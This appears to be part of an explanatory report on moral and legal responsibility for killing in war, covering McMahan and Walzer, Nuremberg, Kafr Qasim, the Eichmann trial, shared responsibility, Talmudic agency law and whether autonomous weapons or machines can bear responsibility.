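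Soldiers and civilians differ greatly in these respects. An armed soldier in a war zone is prepared to kill if the occasion arises, so he puts innocent people at serious risk even if he never fires. The carrier's planes could not fly without its support crew. A civilian's vote, however, almost never changes who governs, and taxes are compulsory and mostly pay for worthwhile things. McMahan compares civilians to the ordinary drivers in your area, who expose you to a small risk, and soldiers to a driver who intends to run you over if he finds you.

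McMahan explains that a soldier with very little responsibility can still be liable to be killed, because liability differs from desert. If one of two people has to die, and one is slightly responsible for this while the other is not responsible at all, it is fairer for the responsible one to die. He still does not deserve to die, and if the two could share the harm, they should.

McMahan's answer about civilians is convincing, but it makes his theory look more like Walzer's, because it distinguishes the soldier from the taxpayer mostly by how dangerous each is. The two theories still differ on soldiers. Walzer holds that the border guard's rifle makes him a legitimate target, which McMahan denies.

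McMahan finds it harder to account for soldiers who are not liable but look just like those who are. If about 95 per cent of the enemy are liable, he thinks a soldier can reasonably treat each of them as liable, and that the deaths of the others are like civilian deaths that are a side effect of an attack. In his example, a helicopter crew see a hundred men in uniform, know that one is a civilian whom the enemy have forced to wear it, and shoot all hundred one by one. He argues that the crew do not violate the ban on intentionally killing the innocent, because they make a reasonable mistake about who the civilian is.

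That is plausible for one civilian among ninety-nine soldiers. But McMahan says the same could be true if the numbers were reversed. His explanation fails there, because a crew who knew that ninety-nine of the hundred were civilians could not reasonably believe that any particular man they aimed at was a soldier.

### Nuremberg, Kafr Qasim and the Eichmann trial

Courts have held individuals responsible for killing in war without settling this debate. When the Allies tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg after the Second World War, the defence argued that international law applied only to states and that a state's sovereignty protected the people who acted for it. The judges rejected this in 1946, writing that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities" and that the law could be enforced only by punishing those men.

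The tribunal supports McMahan less than it may seem to, because it convicted leaders of waging aggressive war but did not treat every German soldier who had crossed a border as a murderer. McMahan notes that the law still does not punish ordinary soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war. The law is therefore closer to Walzer's theory, since it holds most soldiers responsible only for how they fight.

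Many people accused of atrocities have pleaded that they were obeying orders. In 1921 a German court at Leipzig rejected this excuse from two submarine officers who had taken part in an attack on lifeboats from a hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle, because anyone would have known that such an order was illegal. Under the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, orders did not free a defendant from responsibility but could reduce his sentence. The judges added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible".

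An Israeli military court had to apply the same idea to its own country's forces. On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war, the army brought forward the curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Many people from Kafr Qasim were out at work and did not know about the change. Border policemen, under orders to shoot anyone who broke the curfew, killed nearly fifty of them as they came home, including women and children.

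Soldiers have a legal duty to obey, so the court had to say when they had a duty to disobey. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning flies over a manifestly unlawful order like a "black flag". Under this test, a soldier may carry out an order with a hidden legal defect, but he must refuse one that is plainly criminal. In several neighbouring villages, officers under the same curfew orders held their fire, which suggests that moral choice was possible.

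Halevy was also one of the three judges who tried Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961. Eichmann had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, but said he had obeyed orders and had never killed anyone himself. The court held that his distance from the killing did not reduce his responsibility, and that responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who uses the "fatal instrument" and towards the higher levels of command. Israel had been much more lenient over Kafr Qasim. The men convicted in that case were free by 1960, and the brigade commander responsible for the curfew received only a token fine.

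Some scholars doubt that courts understand soldiers well enough to judge them in this way. Armies train people to obey quickly and to act as a unit. Song, who writes on international criminal law, draws on social psychology and sociology to question whether the law's view of human agency fits people shaped by military institutions. This is a reason to be careful about blaming soldiers, and perhaps to blame the people who shaped them, but the officers in the neighbouring villages had also been through military institutions.

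### Can a soldier give a machine permission to kill him?

Both camps rely on human beings who can obey or refuse. Walzer calls soldiers instruments, but he also expects them to spare prisoners, which an instrument cannot choose to do. Kutz's political permission belongs to people who have joined their wills. McMahan asks the most of soldiers, because he wants them to decide whether to fight at all. Walzer's argument from danger is the only part of the collective view that could work without agency. It explains why soldiers may destroy a drone that is attacking them, but not what would entitle the drone to attack.

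Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, base an objection to autonomous weapons on an account of why a soldier does not wrong an enemy soldier by killing him. They argue that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because these protect other people's rights. We can therefore think of anyone who enlists as giving up his claim against enemy soldiers that they not target him. Enemy soldiers give up the same claim against him, so both can do their jobs. Nobody actually signs such an agreement, and it covers only soldiers of basically just states who follow the rules of war.

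A soldier can give up this claim only to someone capable of having duties, who must understand that moral rules differ from the rules of a game and judge when not to use a permission. Skerker and colleagues think a machine could not do this even if it behaved perfectly, because it has no life of its own to value and so cannot appreciate what it takes from someone else.

An officer cannot pass his permission to kill on to a machine. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant see her papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the soldier it kills, even if he could permissibly have shot that soldier himself. A missile officer on a submarine does not wrong distant targets in this way, because he does the targeting himself.

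Skerker and colleagues do not claim that this outweighs every benefit of autonomous weapons. They mainly aim to explain why people who accept the moral equality of combatants find these weapons repugnant, and they leave conscripts aside. They also discuss a referee's objection. If an autonomous weapon is too crude to follow the rules of war, it is only a means by which the officer kills. If it can follow them, it must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give up their claims to it after all.

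They accept the point about crude weapons, but deny that a sophisticated weapon must be a moral agent. It might follow the rules better than people do simply because it makes fewer errors of fact and execution, such as mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting too slowly.

This shows that a machine could follow the rules without being a moral agent, but not that it would be anything more than a means. If an officer who uses a crude autonomous weapon does the killing himself, it is odd to think that better sensors and quicker reactions would turn the weapon into a subordinate to whom he has delegated the job. The accountant and the executive both delegate their work to other people. For their objection to succeed, Skerker and colleagues would need to explain at what point the officer stops being the one who targets the enemy.

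McMahan's theory gives the objection even less support. On his account, a soldier becomes liable to attack because of what he has done, whether or not he consents. It is hard to see why a liable soldier would regain his right not to be attacked when the attacker sends a machine. A machine would wrong a soldier who is not liable, but so would a rifleman.

Individualists have a different reason to worry about autonomous weapons. According to Lazar, McMahan thinks that belief in the moral equality of combatants gives unscrupulous politicians armies willing to serve unjust ends, and that there would be fewer wars if soldiers believed they could fight justly only for a just cause. This argument depends on soldiers who might refuse to fight. Engineers may be able to build a weapon that rejects an order to fire on villagers coming home from work, but a government planning an unjust war has no reason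 to buy one that would refuse to fight in it.

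## Can responsibility for a killing be divided or handed to someone else?

The officers near Kafr Qasim who held their fire show that a soldier can sometimes stay out of a killing. Soldiers who do take part usually act alongside others, and that gives them two familiar ways to feel less responsible. A soldier may think he bears only a small part of the responsibility because many people did the killing together, or none because someone else gave the order or pulled the trigger.

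### Does sharing a killing make each part smaller?

Suppose six soldiers shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent. All six bullets hit him, and any one of them would have killed him. Each soldier seems to be responsible for the whole death rather than a sixth of it.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this way of dividing responsibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that "responsibility is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". Blaming one soldier for a death does not reduce the blame due to another. If each death carried a fixed amount of responsibility, an officer could order sixty men to fire instead of six, and each would bear a tenth as much.

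Michael Zimmerman argued for the same conclusion in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). His argument is roughly that a person's responsibility depends on facts about that person, such as what he did, what he intended and whether he acted freely. A soldier who shoots the prisoner alone and one who shoots him as a member of the squad both aim at a man they know to be innocent, and both could have refused. Having five others shoot as well changes none of this, so all six soldiers can be fully responsible for the same death.

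Being in a squad can still reduce a man's responsibility. Someone who would have refused to shoot on his own may find it much harder to refuse with five comrades beside him and a sergeant behind him. If so, the pressure makes him less responsible, and it would do so to the same degree if the other five had secretly decided to miss.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that counting shares also gives bad advice. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and raising the lift to save them takes the weight of four people on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If you count shares, you save 100 ÷ 4 = 25 people by joining and only ten by leaving, so you should join. But if you join, only the hundred miners are saved, when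 all hundred and ten people could have been.

In Parfit's second case, nobody can take your place, so all hundred miners will die unless you join, but you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still twenty-five, which is less than fifty, so if you count shares you will go elsewhere, and a hundred people will die so that fifty can live. In both cases it would be better to ask how many more miners will live if you join. That number is zero in the first case, because someone else can take your place, and a hundred in the second.

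This better question has an awkward answer for the firing squad, because no single soldier's shot changed the outcome. The other five bullets would have killed the prisoner anyway. Counting the difference each soldier made would leave him responsible for nothing, which is even less than the sixth of a death he gets if we count shares. Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The six soldiers together killed the prisoner, and each knowingly did his part. Parfit was writing about which acts are wrong rather than whom to blame, but it would be strange to say that all six soldiers acted wrongly while nobody is responsible for the death.

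Some firing squads have loaded one rifle with a blank, so that no member can be sure he fired a real bullet. In a squad of six, each man fires believing there is a five-in-six chance that he is about to shoot the prisoner. The blank may help him sleep, but it gives him no better justification to offer the prisoner's family.

### Degrees and shares

People involved in the same killing can bear different degrees of responsibility. A sergeant who picked out the prisoner and threatened the reluctant soldiers is more responsible than a frightened conscript.

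The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that someone whose wrongdoing helps to cause a loss should have to pay for it only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed. This view of legal liability looks like the opposite of Nozick's, but it is sensible for compensation. If the prisoner's widow has lost her husband's income, she should not collect it six times over, so whatever one soldier pays does reduce what the others owe.

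In *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021), Kaiserman argues that how responsible a person is for an outcome depends on that person and his relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. Responsibility can therefore come in degrees without being divided among the people involved. The sergeant is more responsible than the conscript, but this does not reduce the conscript's responsibility. If blame instead followed each soldier's contribution, and that contribution shrank as the squad grew, an officer could reduce each soldier's blame for a killing by assigning sixty riflemen to it.

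### Could anyone have prevented it?

Logicians have tried to make some of these ideas precise. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have acted in a way that was certain to prevent it, whatever everyone else did. In their main example, fifteen kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river. If two factories each dump ten kilograms, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each dumps twenty kilograms at the same time, neither could have been sure of saving the fish, so by this definition neither is responsible and there is a responsibility gap.

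The firing squad is like the factories with twenty kilograms each, since no soldier could have saved the prisoner by lowering his rifle. It is more plausible that the definition is too strict than that nobody is responsible for shooting him, because a person can be responsible for joining in a killing he could not have stopped.

The definition is more useful when people act in turn. Suppose each factory still holds twenty kilograms, but factory B waits to see what factory A does. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because B might have dumped even if A had held back. But A could have held back, which would have ensured that someone was responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov therefore say that A has *second-order responsibility*, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody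 is responsible for the deaths.

With more people, there can be gaps at this level too, which lead to a third order of responsibility and possibly higher ones. Jiang and Naumov prove that if the people in a group act one after another, once each, there is always some order at which someone is responsible. With three people, this happens at the third order or below. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone. The chair is responsible for the lack of anyone to blame for the missing review, rather than for the missing review itself. A general who sends a weapon into the field without deciding who will supervise it would be in the same position.

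It would be simpler if one person answered for everything. Jiang and Naumov report a result about group decisions by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) that shows what this would require. Three officers, for example, might vote on a strike by deciding whether the man is a combatant, whether killing him would be of real military value, and whether the danger to civilians is acceptable. The strike goes ahead if a majority says yes to each question. If each officer says no to a different question, all three oppose the strike, but every question passes by two votes to one and the strike goes ahead.

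It is hard to blame any single officer for that decision, since none of them could have been sure of preventing it. Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, which is whether a person failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. Even so, they show that a procedure of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person dictates the result. (Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different people are responsible for different aspects of a decision.)

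An army could give the commander the only vote, but he would still rely, as Sharon did, on other people to tell him who is in the house, so some fragmentation seems unavoidable in practice. It is also fairly tolerable. If one officer answers for calling the man a combatant and another for the estimate of civilian deaths, the dead man's family can still get an explanation, though they will have to ask more than one person.

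### Ten men with ten sticks

The Talmud discusses a case much like the firing squad, in which ten men beat a man with ten sticks and he dies (Sanhedrin 78a). Most of the rabbis exempt all ten, whether they struck him together or one after another. Rabbi Judah ben Beteira says that if they struck in turn, the last man is liable, because he brought the death closer.

Rabbi Yohanan traces the dispute to Leviticus 24:17, which prescribes death for someone who strikes down *kol nefesh adam*. The word *kol* can mean "all" or "any". The majority understand the verse to mean all of a person's life, so a killer is liable only if he takes the whole of it. Judah ben Beteira understands it to mean any life, so a killer is liable even if he takes only what the victim had left. Another rabbi, Rava, narrows the disagreement by saying everyone accepts that a court cannot execute a person for killing someone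 who already had a fatal injury to an organ, and can execute a person for killing someone who was dying naturally. A man whom nine others have beaten nearly to death falls between these cases, and the rabbis disagree about which of the two he resembles.

The majority's ruling exempts the ten men only from execution, though it looks like the mistake Nozick described and many readers will find it appalling. The rabbis were deciding whether a court could put someone to death, so they had reason to demand proof that this particular defendant had taken this life. Ten men who beat someone to death have plainly done wrong, and the ruling doesn't deny it. A legal system can therefore leave a gap in legal liability, even deliberately, when everyone involved is morally responsible.

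Judah ben Beteira's rule is easier to apply when the men strike in turn, because there is always a last blow. Brody's suggestion that people could agree to hold the last human decision-maker responsible for an autonomous weapon has the same advantage. Both could also place responsibility on someone who contributed little, since the last blow may have been the lightest and come from the man who had least to do with planning the attack.

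### "There is no agency for transgression"

In rabbinic law people can do many things through an agent, including getting married, and the general rule is that a person's agent is like himself. Nevins (2019), an American rabbi, examines what these rules imply for machines in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a responsum, or written answer to a question of Jewish law. He explains that the general rule has an important exception: there is no agency for wrongdoing. If A tells B to take an ox from C's barn and B does so, B is the thief and cannot plead that he was following instructions. The Talmud (Kiddushin 42b) gives the reason as a question: if the master says one thing and the student another, whom should we obey? Here God is the master and A is the student, so B should have refused. A is still morally culpable for leading B into wrongdoing.

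Kiddushin 43a applies the exception to murder. If a man tells his agent to go and kill someone, the agent is liable and the sender is exempt. Shammai the Elder, speaking in the name of the prophet Haggai, disagrees and holds the sender liable. He cites King David, who arranged for Uriah to die in battle against the Ammonites. The prophet Nathan accused David of killing Uriah "with the sword of the Ammonites" (2 Samuel 12:9). Nathan did not blame the Ammonite archers or Joab, the general who carried out David's instructions.

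The Talmud considers whether Shammai meant only that Heaven would punish the sender. The majority also think the sender faces Heaven's judgment, so on this reading the two sides disagree only about how severe it will be. The Talmud also suggests that the majority could explain David's case by saying that Uriah had rebelled against the king, so David deserved no more punishment for his death than for the Ammonites' use of their swords. Nathan evidently thought otherwise, since he had just used a story about a stolen lamb to trick David into condemning himself.

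The exception, that there is no agency for wrongdoing, assumes an agent who could have refused. Bava Metzia 10b tests this assumption with a courtyard, which in rabbinic law can acquire property for its owner. If the courtyard acts as his agent, it is hard to see how he could be liable for using it to steal. Ravina and Rav Sama give different reasons why he is still liable. Ravina answers that the exception covers only agents who are under an obligation themselves, and a courtyard has no obligations. Rav Sama answers that it covers only agents who can choose whether to act, and a courtyard cannot refuse what people put in it.

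The Talmud goes on to a case in which the two answers give different results. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but an ordinary Israelite may. Suppose a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorced woman on his behalf. The Israelite is free to refuse, but the prohibition does not apply to him. The priest is liable for what his agent does under Ravina's test but not under Rav Sama's.

The rule is different for deaf-mutes, people of unsound mind and children, who can move about but whom the rabbis considered incapable of legal responsibility. According to Mishnah Bava Kamma 6:4, someone who sends a fire with such a messenger is exempt in a human court for the damage it does, but liable in the judgment of Heaven. If he sends it with a competent adult, the adult is liable. Later rabbis made the sender's exemption depend on what he had handed over (Bava Kamma 59b). Hezekiah exempts the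 sender if it was a glowing coal, which the messenger had to fan, but not if it was already a flame. Rabbi Yohanan exempts him even for a flame, and holds him liable only if he supplied wood, kindling and a lamp.

Sanhedrin 77b makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect force. Someone ties a man up and releases a stream of water on him. If the water's first force kills the man, the person who released it is liable, as though he had shot an arrow. If the water flows on and kills by what the Talmud calls second force, he has only caused the death indirectly, and a court cannot execute him. On the same page, a man shoots an arrow at someone holding a shield. If anyone snatches the shield away before the arrow lands, even the archer himself, the archer is exempt, because the shield would have stopped the arrow at the time he shot it.

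### One strike under all these rules

Suppose a colonel switches on an autonomous drone over an enemy town and sets it to attack men carrying rocket launchers. Three hours later, it detects a surveyor with a tripod on his shoulder and kills him. Nobody approved that attack, but the colonel had read a report warning that the drone made this kind of mistake. In rabbinic law, the colonel's liability depends on what we compare the drone to.

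If a colonel told a sniper to shoot a man they both knew to be a harmless surveyor, the majority in Kiddushin would hold the sniper liable and exempt the colonel, while Shammai would hold the colonel liable. The majority would exempt the colonel because the sniper should have listened to God instead of him. That reason doesn't apply if the colonel sends a drone. The majority's rule would therefore give him more legal protection for sending a human being than for sending a machine, contrary to the common worry that commanders will use machines to escape responsibility.

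If the drone is like a courtyard, the colonel is liable by both tests, at least for now. By Ravina's test, he would remain liable however capable the drone became, unless it somehow came under the law itself. By Rav Sama's test, his liability depends on how passive the drone is. A drone that can hold its fire is less passive than a courtyard, and if engineers built one that could really refuse an order, it would be in the same position as the Israelite whom the priest sent.

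If the drone is more like a child with a torch, the colonel is exempt in a human court and liable only before Heaven. One could try to reconcile this with the case of the courtyard using the Tur, a medieval code that Nevins cites. It holds that deaf-mutes, people of unsound mind and children cannot be agents because they lack understanding, so what a child does with a torch is not the sender's act. A courtyard also lacks understanding, but it cannot move. The drone can move like the child and has no mind, like the courtyard, so neither comparison settles the matter. Rabbi Yohanan's test is more helpful because it depends on what the sender supplied. The colonel supplied the explosive, the sensors, the description of the target and the place to look for it, which is a lot like supplying the wood, the kindling and the lamp.

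The distinction between direct and indirect force favours the colonel. A missile that flies where he aims it counts as his arrow, but this drone circled for three hours and then singled out the surveyor using its own sensors, so a court might attribute the death to indirect, or "second", force. Nevins describes a similar argument about self-driving cars by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka. They rely partly on the medieval commentator Nahmanides, who said that an animal pulling a plough is just a tool in a craftsman's hands, whereas a donkey carrying a load walks of its own accord. A self-driving car is more like the donkey, because it controls its own stops and turns. Likewise, someone who sets a dog on an enemy has done something forbidden, but the law does not treat him as the direct cause of the bite.

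Sprung and Malka's argument excuses passengers more convincingly than it excuses the colonel. The passengers want to get to the office and have no reason to expect an accident, whereas the colonel wanted his drone to kill someone and had been told how it might kill the wrong person.

The shield rule would favour him even more. Suppose the drone needed an officer's approval for each attack when the colonel launched it, and someone later switched that requirement off. The officer would count as a kind of shield, so the colonel would be exempt, even if he had switched it off himself. Perhaps a court should be this cautious before it executes anyone, but it would be absurd to conclude that the colonel was not responsible for the surveyor's death.

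These rules come from different areas of law, including theft, damages and murder, so a rabbinic court would not simply combine them. They differ mainly on what a court may do to the colonel. In his twelfth-century code, Maimonides considers a person who hires a killer, one who sends his slaves to kill, and one who ties a man up in front of a lion. He says each is a shedder of blood who deserves death at the hands of Heaven, and that a king may execute him but a court cannot. An autonomous drone is somewhat like both the slave and the lion, and Maimonides considers the person who used either one guilty.

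The rabbis therefore come close to Nozick's view when they consider judgment by Heaven rather than by human courts. A person who sends a killer is no less responsible for sending him, whether the killer is a human who is also responsible or a machine that cannot bear responsibility.

### What Nevins and Berman conclude

Little rabbinic writing addresses autonomous weapons. Grossman (2024) leaves them out of *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* because he had found so little about them, and refers readers to Nevins and the Israeli scholar Nadav Berman.

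Nevins wrote his responsum for the Conservative movement's law committee, which approved it in June 2019 by eighteen votes to none. He thinks artificial intelligence currently functions like a tool, with neither obligations nor free will, so liability stays with "the person, not the machine". He considers it as absurd to whip a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian as to punish a courtyard for stealing a goat. He is less definite about which person should be liable. The candidates include the designer, manufacturer, vendor and user. He proposes whoever is most responsible for the specific action, but allows that several people may have to share the liability.

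Nevins also recognises that the rules about indirect force could let all of these people off. He quotes Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who worried that a brilliant thief could carry out the perfect robbery by causing everything indirectly, and who called on leading rabbis to address this. Nevins himself rules that autonomous systems must not use lethal force against human beings without human direction. He argues that without this ban there would be an "accountability gap", and commanders might use these weapons without fear of being held personally responsible. He is more relaxed about systems that defend against missiles or malware.

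This argument seems to conflict with what he says about agents. If liability stays with the person who sends a machine, it is not clear where the gap comes from. Perhaps he means that the commander would be morally responsible but that a court might be unable to punish him, because the machine's force was not his own. That would be a good reason to change the rule about indirect force, but it would be a reason to ban the weapons only if nobody could change the rule or if courts could not enforce the new one. Nevins also has a reason for the ban that does not depend on punishment, which is his belief that only humans have the right to make decisions about life and death.

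His discussion of the Sabbath may offer a better way to draw the line. A person who wants to walk further than usual on the Sabbath can leave food at a certain spot beforehand. According to Eruvin 31b, sending the food with an elephant or a monkey does not count unless he has asked another person to receive it from the animal. Nevins infers that a non-human agent may carry out the middle of a ritual task if a qualified person both begins and completes it. He does not extend this to weapons, but it fits them rather well. If a drone carried a missile to the town and then waited for an officer to choose the target, the officer would be like the person who receives the food. The colonel's drone chooses the target itself, so nobody fills that role.

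Berman (2020), in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, focuses more on whether an agent can refuse. He does not claim to settle the law, and he thinks static defensive weapons are permissible and perhaps obligatory. He has doubts about offensive weapons, which he explains with two stories from the books of Samuel.

In 1 Samuel 22, King Saul suspects the priests of Nob of conspiring with David and orders his guards to kill them. The guards refuse, so Saul turns to Doeg the Edomite, who does it. For Berman, a soldier is an ethical agent only if he can call an order illegal and refuse to carry it out. But programmers are trying to build weapons that obey their commanders, and Berman doubts that they could, or would, build in a real capacity for conscientious objection. He thinks such weapons will be hard to justify in Jewish law until programmers resolve this conflict.

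His other story is the death of Uriah. Drawing on a book by Moshe Halbertal and Stephen Holmes, Berman argues that David used a chain of agents to hide his part in the killing, though Nathan was not fooled. Berman concludes that a ruler is still responsible for what he set in motion, even when he is far from the battlefield. He fears that with an autonomous weapon it would be unclear which person was responsible. He also suggests that armies should require at least two soldiers to be present when they use offensive drones, partly because biblical law requires more than one witness before a court can put someone to death.

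The story of Uriah's death supports Berman's case against machines less than he suggests. Everyone David used to have Uriah killed was human, and none of them is said to have refused. If David had sent a drone instead, he would have been just as responsible, and his responsibility might have been easier to prove. The story is a good argument for Shammai's view that the sender is liable, whoever or whatever he sends.

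The killing at Nob better supports Berman's argument. The guards' refusal did not save the priests, because Doeg was willing to kill them, but it kept the guards out of the killing and gave Saul a chance to reconsider. If Saul had used an autonomous weapon, he would have been no less responsible for the priests' deaths, but no one would have had the chance to refuse his order.

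## Could a machine bear responsibility for a killing?

Nevins and Berman both assume that a machine cannot bear responsibility. The argument built on Ezekiel's principle also depends on this, since one of its premises is that a machine is not a moral agent. If that premise is false, the argument fails. The colonel's drone could then bear responsibility for killing the surveyor, and nobody would need to find a human who does.

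To answer for a killing, a machine would have to respond to moral reasons and understand blame. Some philosophers add that it must be able to suffer punishment. It would also have to be the same subject when it is held to account as it was when it fired. This requirement is easy to overlook because each human being has only one body.

### Agents without minds

The quickest way to reach a favourable answer is to require less of a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders did this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), arguing for a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. On their account, we choose which aspects of an agent's behaviour to observe and set a threshold for them. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if some violate it.

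By this standard the drone acted badly, and an investigator could establish that without any theory of what goes on inside it. That finding would help an army decide which drones to ground. But Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" more broadly than this report has, and they deliberately separate agency from responsibility. The surveyor's widow could use their theory to call the drone evil, but not to identify anyone to blame for the killing.

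### Responding to moral reasons

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient about weapons that do not exist yet, makes a more ambitious case for machines. A robot that has to tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, so its designers will want it to learn from its mistakes. People learn partly from being criticized. The essay concludes that a useful military robot would have to be sensitive to blame and to moral considerations, at least in the area it was built for.

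The essay also argues that engineers could build such a robot. A program that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to things like the safety of its king. Similarly, engineers could train a weapon on recordings of real battles and on simulations, with people scoring the possible actions as morally better or worse. By 2012, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues had built rudimentary software that used a simple version of guilt when responding to battlefield information.

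According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper that rejects their view, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. The first argument has less force against a machine that learns from examples, but the second is harder to answer. A drone might hold its fire whenever it detects a white flag without caring about the life of the man holding it.

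Soldiers also learn to spare prisoners through praise and punishment, but they can later ask whether their instructors were right. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, uses this ability to distinguish having autonomy from acting autonomously. A weapon acts autonomously if it works without supervision, but it has autonomy only if it can reflect on the criteria people gave it and reject them. He thinks that a weapon without autonomy is still an object of its operator's will, however much it has learned.

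### Ann, Beth and the robot

An argument that machines can't be responsible because they lack some capacity could fail as soon as engineers supply that capacity. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible because of how it came to have those values.

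They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, having thought carefully about her life, values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and would endorse her new life if she reflected on it. The two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, but only Ann is autonomous.

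Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is more like Beth. Roughly, Mele calls a value compelled if a person cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. A robot can learn a great deal for itself, but it needs a goal before it has any motive to learn. That goal might be a reward function, a rule that scores how well the robot is doing. Somebody else chose the goal and the robot cannot get rid of it, so everything the robot learns in pursuit of it is tainted too.

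Hakli and Mäkelä respond to the objection that genes and upbringing program human beings too. They argue that the kind of influence matters, and describe a soldier's son who is able to outgrow the upbringing that shaped him. He takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but grows uneasy after a couple of years of killing and ends up a peace activist.

Beth's case is disturbing because the dean overrode values she already had, whereas a new robot has no values to override. Mele addresses this with a case in which a devil creates a person with certain values already fixed, but it is less clear that such a person could never be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that a value can be compelled even if no agent put it there. Evolution gave humans some desires that are very hard to shed, so the mercenary's son must owe his autonomy to his ability to revise his other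 values. A robot with the same ability would then be as autonomous as he is. The argument therefore depends on a capacity after all, one that engineers might supply.

Their argument still holds for machines that cannot revise their basic goals. It also rules out a compromise in which the drone takes a small part of the responsibility and the colonel takes the rest. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. This seems right, because even partial responsibility for a killing requires being able to answer for it.

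### Blame and punishment

The Gradient gives its imagined robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that the robot has done wrong and how seriously, and that leads it to revise its judgements. This state need not feel like anything. Two purposes of blame are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Blaming a robot would serve both purposes if the robot revised its judgements in response and told people so, and the essay concludes that such a robot would deserve the blame.

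Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* also starts from what people do when they hold each other responsible, and argues that robots that follow moral rules could join the moral community. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness first. But machine guilt as described is much like what happens when someone tells a spam filter that it has blocked a friend's email. The filter registers the error and does better next time, but nobody thinks it has understood a reproach. The widow presumably wants the drone to make fewer mistakes about tripods, but if she blames it, she also wants it to grasp that it killed her husband.

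The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer robots* (2007) that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a proper object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. To hold a machine responsible, we must therefore be able to imagine punishing it. He suggests that its employers could dock its wages, if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors or, for war crimes, destroy it.

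He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the machine's gears were grinding for lack of oil, or that it could not go online to play chess. For it to count as punishment, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it something if we later learned that another weapon had dropped the bomb. He finds a similar problem with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not fully understand what they do, so they cannot connect a punishment with a crime.

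The Gradient's essay accepts that a robot without feelings could not suffer punishment in the strict sense. It proposes "punishment*", which means doing the same things to the robot, such as disabling or destroying it, to condemn what it did. People punish each other to deter, to teach, to restore trust and to express condemnation, and punishment* could serve all these purposes. If something is still missing, the essay suggests that it is the pleasure of hurting someone, which we should be glad to give up.

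That is a fair challenge to Sparrow, whose requirement is hard to accept for anyone who thinks punishment is mainly for deterrence or education. But the essay also admits that designers could make a robot revise its judgements as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, with no need for punishment*. If a message would correct the drone as well as destroying it would, then destroying it serves only the people watching.

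### Which drone would the court punish?

Suppose a court tried the machine anyway. The colonel's drone ran a model whose behaviour depended on its *weights*, the numbers that training had fixed. Four hundred other drones use the same weights. The court would have to decide whether the defendant was the copy running on the colonel's drone that afternoon, the weights, or all four hundred and one drones.

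The copy of the software running on the drone is the best candidate for the surveyor's killer, since it received the images and fired the missile. But it may not have lasted long. If the drone shut down after landing and kept no memory of the flight, nothing is left that could remember the killing or regret it. Even if a court ordered the army to destroy the drone, the same software would be flying in a new one the next day.

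The weights last longer, and they help to explain why the drone mistook a tripod for a rocket launcher. But they are a file, which does nothing until someone runs it. The natural response to the mistake would be to retrain the model, which changes the weights. A man who reforms in prison is still the man who committed the crime, and he usually remembers it. It is much less clear whether a retrained model is the same offender with better judgement or a different one.

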